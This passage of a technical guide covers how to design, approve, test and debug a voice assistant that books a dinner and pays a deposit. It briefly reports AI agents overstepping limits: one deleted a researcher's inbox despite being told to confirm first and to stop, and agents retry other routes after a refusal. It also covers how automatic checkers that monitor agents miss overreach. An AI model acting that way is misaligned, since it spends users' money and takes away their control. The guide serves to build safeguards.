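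The orchestrator can then refuse to pay while `deposit_below` has an unconfirmed alternative.

This record can also serve as the authoritative account of the task. Every part reads from it, but only the orchestrator's ordinary code writes to it, so the language model's output alone can't mark a booking as complete. The record should identify people by contact number instead of name. According to Mint, Meta's Muse agent merged two children with the same first name into one on a birthday guest list, and the parent noticed only because she checked the list herself. The restaurant's system remains the authority on a booking's status, so the orchestrator has to refresh its own copy. The status needs at least three possible values: confirmed, failed and unknown. Gemini's alarm bug occurred because there was no proper way to record an unknown status.

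Validation works best at each boundary, while the information needed for a check still exists. How much it helps depends on how many errors it repairs. When the five steps each fail 3% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 86% of the time. If checks repair 80% of those failures, each step's failure rate drops to 0.6% and the chain succeeds 97% of the time. If they repair only 30%, the chain reaches 90%. The 30% rate is closer to the repair rates that Ray and Barres found for spoken values. Checks against the contacts or a restaurant's records should do better, because code can compare the values exactly.

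The limit on retries should depend on the type of error. After a timeout, the orchestrator can try again once it knows that the original call didn't go through. After a "no such contact" error, the same call will fail every time, so the orchestrator should reject an identical call and require new information, such as a spelling from the user. Two attempts is a sensible limit for a spoken assistant, since the user probably hears nothing while waiting.

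When parts disagree, the assistant should stop any step that depends on the answer.

| Disagreement | Who can settle it | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser's first choice is "fifty" and its second is "fifteen" | The user | The deposit |
| The booking call timed out, but the card shows a £40 charge | The restaurant | A second booking, and any report of failure |
| The tool call asked for 19:15, but the confirmation gives 20:15 | The restaurant, then the user | Priya's invitation |
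| The calendar shows the dinner, but the restaurant has no record of it | The restaurant | Any statement that the table is booked |

The stopping rule should be written in ordinary code. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often noticed a contradiction and carried on, and that they checked reliably only when the system forced them to, for example with an automatic comparison that rejected mismatched results. The rule should also be narrow, because an assistant that stops all work at every mismatch would be exhausting to use. The assistant can keep searching for restaurants while it asks about the deposit. If the restaurant is slow to answer, it can say, "Harbour Kitchen hasn't confirmed yet, so I haven't invited Priya."

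## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The developer has to decide in advance which steps need approval, meaning a person's explicit consent to a specific action before the assistant carries it out. Asking before every step of the dinner request would interrupt the user at least five times, and most people would rather phone the restaurant. But an assistant that never asked could pay a deposit because of one misheard word.

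### Ranking the steps

Whether a person must approve an action depends mostly on four things: how easily the user can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do, whether it affects other people, and how certain the assistant is of the details. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list and adds novelty, because an action the agent has never taken before deserves more scrutiny than a routine one. The table lists the steps from lowest to highest risk. The last row isn't part of the original request, but the user might ask for it later.

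| Step | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who else it affects | Main doubt | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search restaurants and check the user's calendar | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Nobody | None | No |
| Hold a table for ten minutes | The hold expires | Almost none | The restaurant, briefly | Time and party size | No |
| Add the dinner to the user's calendar | Yes, in seconds | A few minutes, if the user notices | Nobody | Morning or evening | No, but report it |
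| Invite Priya | Only until she reads it | Embarrassment | Priya | Which Priya | Yes, together with the deposit |
| Pay the £40 deposit | Yes, until 13 January | £40 and a spoiled evening | The restaurant and the guests | "Fifty" or "fifteen" | Yes |
| Cancel after the refund deadline | No | £40 and the table | The restaurant and the guests | Whether the user meant it | Yes, every time |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends approval for every irreversible action, including all emails and purchases. That rule is too broad for a personal assistant. Nobody can unsend a text that says "running ten minutes late", but a mistake in it hardly matters.

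A refundable deposit can be recovered only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the assistant books dinner for Friday 8 January instead of the 15th. The refund deadline passes on Wednesday the 6th, while the user still thinks dinner is more than a week away.

### When a question is worth asking

The assistant should ask for approval when

p × d × L > q

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of errors the question would catch, L is the loss from an error, and q is the cost of asking. The earlier rule for clarifying questions had no d, because the answer to "Which Priya?" usually settles the matter. Approval is a weaker check, since a user can say yes without noticing that anything is wrong.

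Suppose an assistant's booking has an 8% chance of being wrong, and a wrong booking costs the user £50 in money and trouble. Answering a confirmation question takes £0.50 worth of the user's time. If the question catches 35% of errors, close to the best repair rate Ray and Barres found for spoken checks, it saves 0.08 × 0.35 × £50 = £1.40 on average. That is more than £0.50, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong booking would cost only £5, the question saves £0.14 on average, and the assistant should book without asking.

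Which actions a person must approve depends heavily on how carefully the user checks. The 60%, 13.6% and 5% rates in the next table come from studies described below.

| Share of errors caught | Average saving on a £50 loss | Decision | Smallest loss worth a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £2.40 | Ask | £10 |
| 35% | £1.40 | Ask | £18 |
| 13.6% | £0.54 | Ask, but only just | £46 |
| 5% | £0.20 | Don't ask | £125 |

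The least careful users, in the last row, get the fewest questions because asking them achieves little. Without a question, they lose £4 per booking on average (0.08 × £50), and asking would recover only £0.20 of that. A question would waste their time, but their payments are still risky, so the developer needs another way to reduce the loss, such as a spending cap or an automatic check.

The harm from needless questions is also easy to underestimate. If they make the user less attentive, each one lowers d for the questions that follow.

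All these numbers are guesses. As with clarifying questions, a developer can use the formula to choose a fixed rule, such as "ask before any payment over £20".

### A calendar assistant from 1999

Microsoft's Eric Horvitz applied the same kind of reasoning to calendar scheduling in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Its first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

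Horvitz gave every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If g is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. These utilities are illustrative:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
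|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut would do nothing when g is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If an unwanted appointment were easy to dismiss, with a utility of 0.5 instead of 0, LookOut would start acting at 60%. Users could also set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut could act on guesses because its mistakes did little harm. It left the appointment open for the user to correct and save, and when it couldn't identify a day, it displayed the whole week. In its hands-free mode, it asked aloud whether to proceed and accepted answers such as "yeah" and "do it". If nobody answered, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An assistant that handles payments should also treat silence as a refusal.

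Horvitz's method covers one decision at a time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended it to tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically checked the result, looked back through the steps for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the total expected time, including time spent redoing work.

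In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. For the dinner, a check at the end would come after the assistant had paid the deposit, so it should ask for approval during the hold.

### How carefully people check

Estimates of d, the share of errors people catch, vary widely. The lowest come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

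An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent that handles personal tasks such as email, travel and purchases. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. A second had a model review the actions. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing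 private information.

The third group did worst, letting through 148 of 245 overreaching actions and blocking about 40%. Individual approval blocked roughly 60%, which is 20.1 percentage points more, and the model blocked roughly 54%, which is 14.5 points more than the third group.

People probably did better here than in Anthropic's test because an unwanted purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command. They also saw only 18 actions, more than a third of them overreaching, which gave them good reason to stay alert. In real use, with perhaps one error in every twelve requests, the 60% figure is probably too high.

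In Yan's study, the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the overreaching actions, so fatigue doesn't explain all of the results. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 actions they let through. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, but Yan compared whole designs and so can't isolate the cause.

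People also defer to AI when they don't have a long series of prompts to get through. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". At the University of Pennsylvania, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

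| First experiment (359 people) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half its answers were wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a small payment for each right answer and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. Users of a real assistant rarely get such quick feedback, because someone who approves a restaurant booking for the wrong day may not find out until that day. Approving a booking also differs from solving a puzzle, because users know their own plans and can recognise a wrong date without reasoning. The figures are therefore better evidence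 that people defer to AI than of how often they would miss a booking error.

Habit also makes approvals hard to interpret. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assistant therefore shouldn't stop asking just because a user has quickly approved ten requests.

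### What an approval request should show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also describe a result the user can judge, whereas a permission prompt often shows a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and linked 31 to prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

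For the dinner, one summary of the whole booking is better than separate questions about the table, the deposit and the invitation. On a phone it might look like this:

```
PAY £40 NOW to Harbour Kitchen
Full refund if you cancel by Wed 13 Jan, 19:15

Friday 15 January 2027, 19:15 London time
4 people
Then invite Priya Shah (20:15 in Berlin)

Your conditions: deposit under £50, not Luigi's

[ Pay £40 ]     [ Change ]     [ Cancel ]
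```

As with a read-back, the orchestrator should fill in the restaurant, time, guest and price in the approval request from the tool calls it is about to send, not from the transcript. It should show the user's conditions on a separate line, so that a user who said "fifteen" has a chance to notice that the system misheard it as "£50".

A permission prompt should first state the cost and any departure from the request. If the user asked for a table at 19:15 and the restaurant has one only at 19:45, the top line should begin "19:45, not 19:15". The top line should also include the refund deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from the action.

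The approval covers only these values. Just before paying, the orchestrator compares them with the outgoing payment call, and asks the user again if the deposit has risen to £45 or the hold has expired. It also has to apply this check to every method of payment, or the assistant could repeat the swimsuit purchase made with store credit. If the user refuses the deposit, the assistant shouldn't try another card or look for another restaurant that charges a deposit. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to try alternative paths after a refusal.

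Approval checks belong in ordinary code, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Voice, screens and who may say yes

A spoken version of the summary has to be much shorter: "Pay forty, four zero, pounds to Harbour Kitchen? It's for four on Friday the 15th of January at 7:15 in the evening, and I'll invite Priya Shah. You can cancel until Wednesday evening." This takes around 15 seconds to say. The user can't glance back at the price and may remember only the last detail by the end.

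A spoken "yes" could also be meant for someone else in the room or come from the television. The assistant can reduce this risk by asking the user to say "pay forty pounds", which people are unlikely to say by accident. Saying the amount also gives the user a second chance to notice it, although some people will repeat the phrase without thinking.

A screen is better than a speaker for approving a £40 payment if the user can look at one. The blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted computer agents to explain their plans and confirm assumptions before acting, and were cautious about uses involving financial data. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." For blind users, a phone's screen reader can read the on-screen payment summary aloud and let them move back and forth between its lines, which a kitchen speaker usually doesn't allow.

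The person who says yes must also be entitled to approve the action. A teenager or a dinner guest may have a familiar voice but no right to spend the cardholder's money. The tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that voice models are poor at ignoring bystanders. A one-word answer also provides very little sound for matching a voice.

In a sensible arrangement, the person whose money or data is involved approves the action. The cardholder approves the deposit with a fingerprint on their own phone, whoever made the request. Anyone the household has authorised can approve, by voice, actions that cost little money and can be reversed. Priya controls her own calendar by accepting or declining the invitation. If the cardholder is driving and can't look at the phone, it is better to let the hold expire than to accept a "yes" from someone in the back seat.

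### Alternatives to asking

The developer can also limit the harm from a mistake, or have something other than the user look for it.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it misses | Use for the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | A wrong booking within the cap | £50 per booking, £100 per week |
| Delay with notice | Gives the user time to object | Anything the user doesn't see in time | An invitation that involves no payment |
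| Undo | Makes a mistake cheaper | Mistakes nobody notices | The calendar entry |
| Periodic review | Reveals repeated mistakes | The first mistake | A weekly list of payments and messages |
| Independent checker | Compares the action with the request | Errors already in the transcript | Every booking, before the deposit |

A spending cap works even when the user isn't paying attention. It needs a weekly total as well as a limit per booking, because ten wrong £20 payments cost as much as one of £200. Limits can also make "Always Allow" safer. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, attaches a boundary to each of these permissions, so a user who tapped "Always Allow" for the dinner might allow future deposits at Harbour Kitchen up to £50. The ordinary "Always Allow" it was compared with gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

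Announcing an action and giving the user a few minutes to cancel it suits actions where a mistake would do minor harm. Suppose the user would pay £10 to avoid the embarrassment of a wrong invitation. With the earlier values, asking first saves an average of 0.08 × 0.35 × £10 = £0.28, which is less than the £0.50 it costs. A notice such as "I'll invite Priya Shah in five minutes" might cost only £0.05 in attention. If it catches just 10% of errors, it saves an average of £0.08 and is worth sending. Delays don't suit deposits, because the assistant would be treating silence as consent and the restaurant may give the table away during the wait.

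An undo option is most useful when the assistant reports what it has done in enough detail for the user to spot a mistake. A weekly review comes too late to fix a mistake about Friday's dinner, but it can help the user notice that the assistant keeps choosing the wrong contact named Priya, or that a standing permission is broader than they intended.

The evidence on independent checkers is better, though most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would inconvenience few users. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could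 plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent. For example, it might treat "Sort out dinner with Priya" as permission to pay a deposit. Anthropic says the checker doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

Asking the agent to check its own action helps less. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that work through a series of screens, and asked them at the last one whether to submit or stop. This lowered harmful confirmations by 5–12 percentage points, and by 17–27 points when the fact that should have stopped the agent was on that last screen. The question had almost no effect when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier. The person or program checking the dinner booking should therefore have the user's conditions in view at that moment.

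Voice assistants, unlike coding agents, can mishear the user. If the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", neither a payment token nor a checker that reads the transcript can detect the error. The checker can catch the language model dropping "not at Luigi's" only if the recogniser transcribed those words. Only the user knows what they said, so a checker can't fully replace asking them to confirm, even if it is much better than people at spotting other errors.

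### Fewer interruptions or more?

The best evidence for asking users to approve fewer actions is how experienced users behave. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. They also interrupted it more often with experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

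Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder is less impressed and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also sells the agents and benefits if people let them work alone.

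Letting the user watch and interrupt works better for coding than for payments. A coding task can run for many minutes and the user can usually reverse a bad edit, but a deposit goes through in a second or two, before the user can say "stop". Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible, but nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering. An assistant that mostly sends messages and books tables would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

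There is also good evidence for asking for approval more often. Most of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted checks during the task, and in Yan's study individual approval blocked more overreach than either alternative. But neither result supports asking about everything. One of Zhou and colleagues' early participants said "I'd rather do it myself" if they had to check every step.

For the dinner request, one approval is enough as long as it comes after the hold and before the deposit. If the user goes to Harbour Kitchen every month, a standing permission limited to that restaurant and £50 could replace that approval. A new restaurant, a larger party or a non-refundable deposit should require the user's approval again.

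## Testing the whole assistant and finding the part that failed

A developer who has added approvals, retry limits and read-backs still has to test whether they work together, because good scores for the separate parts can't show that. Negi and colleagues examined a published report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open speech-to-speech model that can call tools. The model scored 82.5% for choosing tools, on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing ones, but it got the whole call right, including every argument value, only 33.0% of the time. Neither figure measures how many tasks it finished, because the test compared its calls with an answer key and never checked a database.

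Improving one skill can also damage another. In a second report, on a hybrid system, training the model to call tools made it start talking during 68.2% of users' pauses, up from 53.2%, an increase that a test of tool calls alone would have missed.

### What to check

To test the dinner request, the developer connects the assistant to a simulated calendar, contact list, restaurant service and bank account, all with known contents. The developer then plays a recording of the request, has a person or a program answer any questions, and compares the records before and after.

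| Where to look | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Calendar | One new event on 15 January at 19:15 London time, with Priya Shah invited |
| Restaurant | One booking for four, anywhere except Luigi's |
| Account | One payment under £50, made after the user approved it |
| Everything else | No other event, message, payment or contact has changed |
| Spoken reply | Every detail matches the records |

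The fourth row is easy to forget. A test that checks only the new event can't detect that the assistant also moved the user's 18:00 meeting to make room for dinner. It is safer to compare complete copies of all the records from before and after the run, and fail the run if any difference isn't on a list of expected changes.

An assistant can make a mistake and still leave the final records correct. It might book the wrong restaurant, Luigi's, then cancel and book Harbour Kitchen, or it might pay the right deposit before the user has agreed to it. The test therefore needs to check the log of actions as well as the final records.

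In some tests, the assistant should change nothing, for example when the user only asks about a deposit or when the request comes from a television. An assistant that stays silent can still fail such a test by making a booking.

Each test also needs many runs. An assistant that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent runs in a row, so 20 clean runs are weak evidence that it can safely make payments. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs. EVA-Bench used five runs per scenario, which were enough to show inconsistency, but a payment feature needs far more.

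The recordings should come from real people with different accents and speech patterns, including people who pause a lot. The developer should look at the results for the group the assistant serves worst as well as the average.

### Few published tests check the outcome

Negi and colleagues surveyed 136 primary works on voice agents published up to 2 October 2026. Of the 91 that evaluate agents, only 13 check the state of an outside system or a log of executed actions, and 10 of those 13 use a simulated caller or environment. Only five of 21 benchmarks that test tool use or completed tasks use recordings of people speaking. Of those five, only Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 runs the tool calls, and its tools are simulated.

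The exact counts are uncertain because an AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, one author accepted each batch, and no second person checked the selection. Papers that ran a check but didn't report it are also counted as not having run it. But the pattern is similar among peer-reviewed evaluations, where 3 of 31 check the outcome.

Negi and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard called TRG, for timing, recovery and grounded outcome. For timing, a developer has to report the delay with its exact start and end points, whether the slowest responses were measured, and whether the assistant spoke at suitable moments. For recovery, the developer has to name the disruption and report whether both the conversation and the task survived it. In the dinner example, a tester might change the party size while the assistant is holding a table, then check what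 it books.

"Grounded outcome" requires evidence from outside the agent, such as the restaurant's own record, that the agent reached the right state. A fourth item, which applies when more than two people take part, covers whom the assistant answered and whose instructions it followed.

Negi and colleagues audited three reports in detail, and none measured the state of the task after an interruption. They also audited ten randomly chosen reports, all of which fell short of the standard. Many of these never claimed to measure completed tasks, so the result is mainly a warning to anyone who relies on them when choosing an assistant. TRG covers only disclosure and produces no score, so a fully compliant report can describe a terrible assistant. Nobody has yet shown that using TRG leads to better decisions.

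### Finding the faulty part by substitution

When a test fails, the developer can correct any part's output and rerun the rest of the chain, as an engineer can with a cascade's transcript. If the dinner booking then succeeds, that part was at fault.

The "correct" output of a part has to mean what a faultless part would have produced from the input it actually received. Suppose the recogniser drops the "not" before "at Luigi's". A faultless language model that received "at Luigi's" would have booked Luigi's. If the developer instead pastes in a tool call that excludes Luigi's, as the user wanted, the booking will succeed and the developer will blame the language model for the recogniser's mistake.

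The procedure is:

1. Restore the calendar, contacts and restaurant availability to their state before the request.
2. Run the request again several times without any repair, to see how often it fails.
3. Repair one part's output, run the later parts the same number of times, and check the final records.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts.
5. If no single repair works, try them in pairs.

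The second step matters because a request that fails only half the time will often succeed after a useless repair. All the reruns have to use simulated services so that they don't make real restaurant bookings.

Suppose a developer tests the assistant on 100 dinner requests and 70 succeed. The table below uses invented numbers to sort the 30 failures by which repairs make them succeed. "Tools" means the calendar tool and the transaction agent.

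| Failed requests | Repair recogniser | Repair language model | Repair tools | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Works | Fails | Fails | Recogniser |
| 8 | Fails | Works | Fails | Language model |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Works | Tools |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Recogniser and language model together |
| 2 | Works | Works | Fails | Recogniser and language model, but either repair is enough |

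In one of the five requests in the fourth row, the recogniser dropped the "not" and the language model left out the time zone. The booking is right only when both errors are fixed. Repairing only the transcript gives the right restaurant but sends Priya the wrong time, and repairing only the language model sends her the right time but for Luigi's, the wrong restaurant.

In the last row, the recogniser wrote "a table for for" and the language model booked for two. Either a correct transcript or a language model that interpreted "for for" as "for four" would have prevented the mistake.

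A perfect recogniser would fix 11 + 2 = 13 requests and raise the total from 70 to 83. A perfect language model would fix 8 + 2 = 10 and raise it to 80. Adding both gains to 70 gives 93, but repairing both parts would produce 96 successes. The sum omits the five double faults, which need both repairs, and double-counts the two requests that either repair would fix. A developer who tests each repair separately could therefore underestimate the value of doing both.

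If a request still fails after all three repairs, the fault may be in the orchestrator, the format used to pass data between parts, or the test's answer key.

Some failures contain no wrong action to replace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small language model. Only 66 of them (11.1%) contained a change by the agent that put the right final state out of reach. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human. The proportion varies a lot; it was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks. If the dinner assistant holds a table and never books it, the repair is to insert the missing booking call.

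### What a trace must hold

Substitution works only if the trace has saved enough to rebuild the request.

| What to save | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| A reference to the audio, stored separately | Check what the user said, and run the recogniser again |
| Candidate transcripts and their scores | See whether "fifty" was a close call |
| Everything the language model received | Run it again with the same date, contacts and instructions |
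| Tool calls and the tools' replies | Separate a bad call from a bad response |
| Each approval, with the exact details shown or spoken | Compare what the user agreed to with what happened |
| The spoken reply | Find false or incomplete reports |
| The version of every model and program | Rebuild the assistant as it was that day |

Developers often save what each part produced but not what it received, which makes faults much harder to locate. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked language models to find the step that caused each failure. The paper's standard method found that step 30% of the time with full traces, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the descriptions of the task and the system.

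Removing content from traces to protect privacy can make faults even harder to locate. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted 216 faults in artificial traces. With full traces, five language models found a fault's exact origin 33.8–97.2% of the time. Three stripped-down versions kept the order and status of events but not what each part had decided. With these, the models could still tell almost perfectly that something had gone wrong, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. Stripping real traces may do less harm, because Zhu and Pu designed the faults so that the decisions held the essential clue. Still, investigators probably couldn't work out why the assistant invited Freya from a log that recorded only "success" and "error" messages.

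But a full trace of the dinner request contains a voice recording, a friend's address, a payment record and perhaps the conversation of guests who never agreed to be recorded. UK and EU data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Very short retention limits don't suit bookings. If the user makes the request on 4 January and the company deletes audio after seven days, the recording is gone on 11 January, four days before anyone arrives at the wrong restaurant. A sensible compromise is to delete the audio a week or two after the dinner and keep the tool calls and version numbers for longer. The developer can also replace names with consistent labels, so that "Priya" is always `PERSON_1` and "Freya" is `PERSON_2`. This hides who they are but still shows the mix-up, which would be lost if every name became "REDACTED". For permanent tests, an actor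 can re-record the failed request with invented names.

### Automated fault-finding

Reading traces by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts took 84 hours in total to label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for the Who&When dataset. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. The paper also tests whether language models can identify the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. Newer systems do this better but still often pick the wrong step.

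| Study and method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, best result for each column | Who&When, all systems | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Their own 220 failures | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | Their own 220 failures | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5, plain log | Who&When, automatically built systems | 67.2% | 46.4% |
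| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5, graph | Who&When, automatically built systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5, graph | Who&When, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The last three rows come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). Their system draws a graph of how each step's output influenced later steps, then follows it backwards from the failure. They report that it gets within three steps of the error 84% of the time on the automatically built systems. Those logs have at most ten steps, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

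High scores can also come from the way people label the data. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule of always blaming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up. On the automatically built systems in Who&When, the best such rule is right only about 16% of the time, so the 55.2% reflects real skill.

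Who&When also attributes each failure to only one error. If several errors qualify as decisive, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the invented table, this rule would attribute 11 + 5 + 2 = 18 failures to the recogniser. A developer who then bought a perfect recogniser would expect 88 successes but get 83.

These tests don't involve speech, and most cover teams of agents. Failures may be easier to locate in an assistant with one language model, since *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes single-agent cases in a newer version of Who&When as nearly solved. For now, a model's diagnosis is best used to decide which substitution to try first. The model should also be allowed to answer that the trace doesn't contain enough evidence. Zhu and Pu gave five models traces that fitted two different causes equally well, and two of the models named a single cause every time, even when told to check the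 evidence first.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade whole conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), by researchers at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The models agreed fairly well with people on how efficiently the agent used its turns and whether it asked for confirmation when needed.

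The main human reviewer and the models disagreed most about irreversible actions. For safety in these cases, the reviewer gave the telecom agent 0.99 out of 1, while GPT-4.1 gave it 0.20 and GPT-5 gave it 0.19. Singh and colleagues think the models sometimes penalised the agent for correctly passing a risky request to a human. The models scored recovery from speech recognition errors too high. For reaching the user's goal after such an error, the reviewer gave the telecom agent 0.05, while the models gave it 0.27 and 0.32.

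Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. When three of them counted how many turns an agent took to recover from an error in one set of telecom conversations, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. It makes sense to check bookings and payments with code, as MTVA-Bench does for tool calls, and leave qualities such as tone to models. A person should review any dispute about whether a payment was safe.

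### When a supplier changes a model

An assistant can change even if its developer does nothing. Suppose the company that supplies the speech recogniser installs a new version without announcing it. The new version makes fewer errors but gives all its words higher confidence scores. The assistant still asks about any number that scores below 0.8. But a misheard "fifty" now scores 0.9, so the assistant doesn't ask about it, and payments may have become less safe.

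Some evidence from real use suggests that replacing one model can have mixed effects. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) examines a cascade that conducts job interviews for the company micro1. After the company switched from Whisper to Google's recogniser, keeping the same language model and voice supplier, the average score for conversation quality rose from 8.32 to 8.64 out of 10, while the score for assessing candidates' skills fell slightly, from 8.15 to 8.07. The two versions ran in different months, and a language model did the scoring, so the recogniser may not be the cause.

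User ratings are unlikely to reveal a bad update. In the same study, they had almost no correlation with the quality scores (0.08 or less, where 1 is a perfect match).

The best protection is a contract that lets the developer stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed the tests. If the supplier doesn't offer this, the developer can run the same set of recordings every day and compare the results request by request. Suppose the number of successes on the 100 dinner requests drops from 70 to 62. Two unrelated samples of 100 could easily differ by that much, but because these are the same requests, the developer can count how many changed. If 10 that used to succeed now fail, and only 2 that used to fail now succeed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to investigate and to require approval for every payment in the meantime.

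After any update, the developer should rerun a small set of complete requests, including payments and cases where the assistant should do nothing, and choose additional tests based on which part changed.

| What changed | Tests to add |
|---|---|
| Endpointing or speech recognition | Pauses, corrections, names, numbers and negations for each group of speakers; how often the assistant asks questions |
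| Language model | Tool calls from correct transcripts; approvals, false reports and repeated runs |
| Calendar tool or transaction agent | Time zones, reminders, timeouts, duplicate bookings and cancellations |
| Speech synthesis | Whether listeners hear names and amounts correctly; whether the assistant reacts to its own voice |
| The model that plays the caller or grades the results | Saved conversations with known grades, and the full test with the assistant unchanged |

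The last row matters because the test also depends on models. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the score of a text-based failure detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, where guessing would score 0.5. A developer who updates the simulated caller and the assistant together won't know which update changed the score.

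## Who is responsible for a wrong action

If an assistant books a table at Luigi's after the user said "not at Luigi's", a trace can show that the speech recogniser dropped the "not", but it doesn't determine who should pay for the wrong booking. At least six parties contribute to the booking, and each can make a different mistake.

| Party | Example of a mistake | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Says "Friday the fifteenth" but means the 22nd | The user |
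| Assistant company | Its orchestrator repeats a payment with a new request key, so the user pays two deposits | The assistant company |
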